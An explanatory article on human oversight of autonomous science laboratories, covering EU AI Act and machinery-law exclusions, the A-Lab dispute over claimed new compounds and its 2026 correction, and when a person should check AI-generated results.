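Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the conditions for a fair approval, but they don't include time.

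Article 14 of the EU AI Act rarely requires an approval gate. A system that runs until someone stops it can comply if the oversight suits the risk. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the law moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education. For AI in certain regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

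Even then, most research laboratories will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built only to run a university's microscope should qualify. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT doesn't qualify merely because a scientist uses it, since its developer also sells it for other work.

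However, losing that exclusion doesn't make a system high-risk. Choosing the next chemical reaction isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. A laboratory is more likely to be affected if its AI helps to diagnose patients or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. The amending law needs particular attention for robots, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) identifies machinery as a special case.

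### The EU machinery regulation

The European Union's machinery regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between them. If software makes decisions as part of a safety function, the machine will have to store data on each decision, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European farm machinery association. Investigators could use this data to check why a robot did or didn't stop.

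European Union machinery law excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A one-off rig built for a two-year project should fit this description, but a standard robotic arm doesn't, because its manufacturer also sells it to factories.

A permanent self-driving laboratory is less likely to qualify for the exclusion. The European Commission's guide to the older directive, which has the same exclusion, limits it to equipment for particular research projects and rules out machinery permanently installed for general research. A university that combines several machines for its own use could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. Legal staff should check whether it does before the engineers finish the system.

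None of these exclusions removes an employer's ordinary duty to protect its staff. The technician with the cut hand can still have a claim even if neither EU regulation covers the agent or the robot.

### The A-Lab dispute

Approved experiments can also produce false claims without hurting anyone. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the original A-Lab paper, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

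The laboratory identified its products with X-ray diffraction, in which the atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Software then adjusted a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern resembled the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, since different structures can give nearly the same pattern.

The most important difficulty was disorder, in which different elements share the same set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. A-Lab's targets were ordered, with each element in its own positions. An ordered crystal often produces X-ray diffraction peaks that a disordered one lacks, but these can be weak or absent if the elements scatter X-rays about equally.

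In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 claimed products, including those made with human intervention, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. They also criticised looking only for evidence that a target is present, because a mixture of known compounds might explain the same diffraction pattern.

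Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the reported compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, as Chemistry World reported. But according to an article in Chemistry in Australia, publication in *Nature* gives such results an authority that an experiment in automation doesn't deserve.

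This objection is persuasive. Testing an AI's unaided analysis is worthwhile, but the researchers could have published that analysis alongside a human check. Once they presented the results as discoveries, they were accountable for them. Under *Nature*'s own policy, an AI model can't be an author because authorship carries accountability.

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36, while the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the original paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials.

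| Account | Result | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 of 58 | The software identified the target, which the paper called novel |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 0 of 43 | The material is new to science |
| Correction, 2026 | 36 of 57 | Manual analysis supports the software's conclusion |

The corrected rate is 63%, which doesn't restore the original claim of discovery. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the correction counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes.

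Their own experiments show how much a stricter standard matters. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three qualified, and ten others formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure. One of those ten, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, lacked the peak at 23.6 degrees that the predicted order should have produced.

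People can also misjudge novelty. Di Gianluca and colleagues selected three compounds and learned only after a more thorough literature search that other researchers had already made them. One was in a standard crystal database, but the Materials Project, a large collection of calculated materials, still labelled it "theoretical". A-Lab had used the same label to choose its supposedly new targets.

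### When a person should verify results

A person with the right expertise should verify a claim of discovery before publication. This is a much fairer gate than an approval prompt at 3 a.m., because the scientists have the raw data, can spend weeks deciding without spoiling a measurement, and can decline to submit the paper. They may need to bring in a crystallographer if nobody on the team has the expertise.

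The Toronto team did this well. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the team then made a sample of the expected compound separately and confirmed that it gave the same signals. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* also reports that the oxidants in second to fourth place were too close to rank reliably, which is more useful than a confident ranking from first to sixth.

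Publications should also separate what a laboratory predicted, what it made and what it confirmed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state which kind of result it reports. Much of the confusion in the A-Lab dispute came from not separating them.

Requiring a person to verify each result before the next experiment starts is harder to justify. A-Lab ran 357 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. A crystallographer who spent half an hour on each diffraction pattern would need about 178 hours, more than ten hours every day. Checking only the 41 claimed successes would take about 20 hours in total.

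Checking the reported successes is also more useful than checking the failures. A-Lab's software stopped working on a target once it judged a synthesis successful, so no later attempt would expose a mistake. After a judged failure, it changed the conditions and tried again, and the next attempt could reveal the error.

A person should therefore check a result before software uses it to choose the next experiment if a mistake would end a line of research, use up something irreplaceable or make the next experiment more dangerous. For example, if software concludes that a reaction gives off little heat and proposes a batch ten times larger, someone should check the heat measurement first. In Toronto, a misread result could waste an injection from a finished sample, so it was reasonable to let the agent continue and check its conclusions afterwards.

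If that later check overturns a result, the laboratory also has to find every experiment that relied on it. The linked events in the October 2026 proposal would make this possible, provided the software recorded which results it used for each choice.
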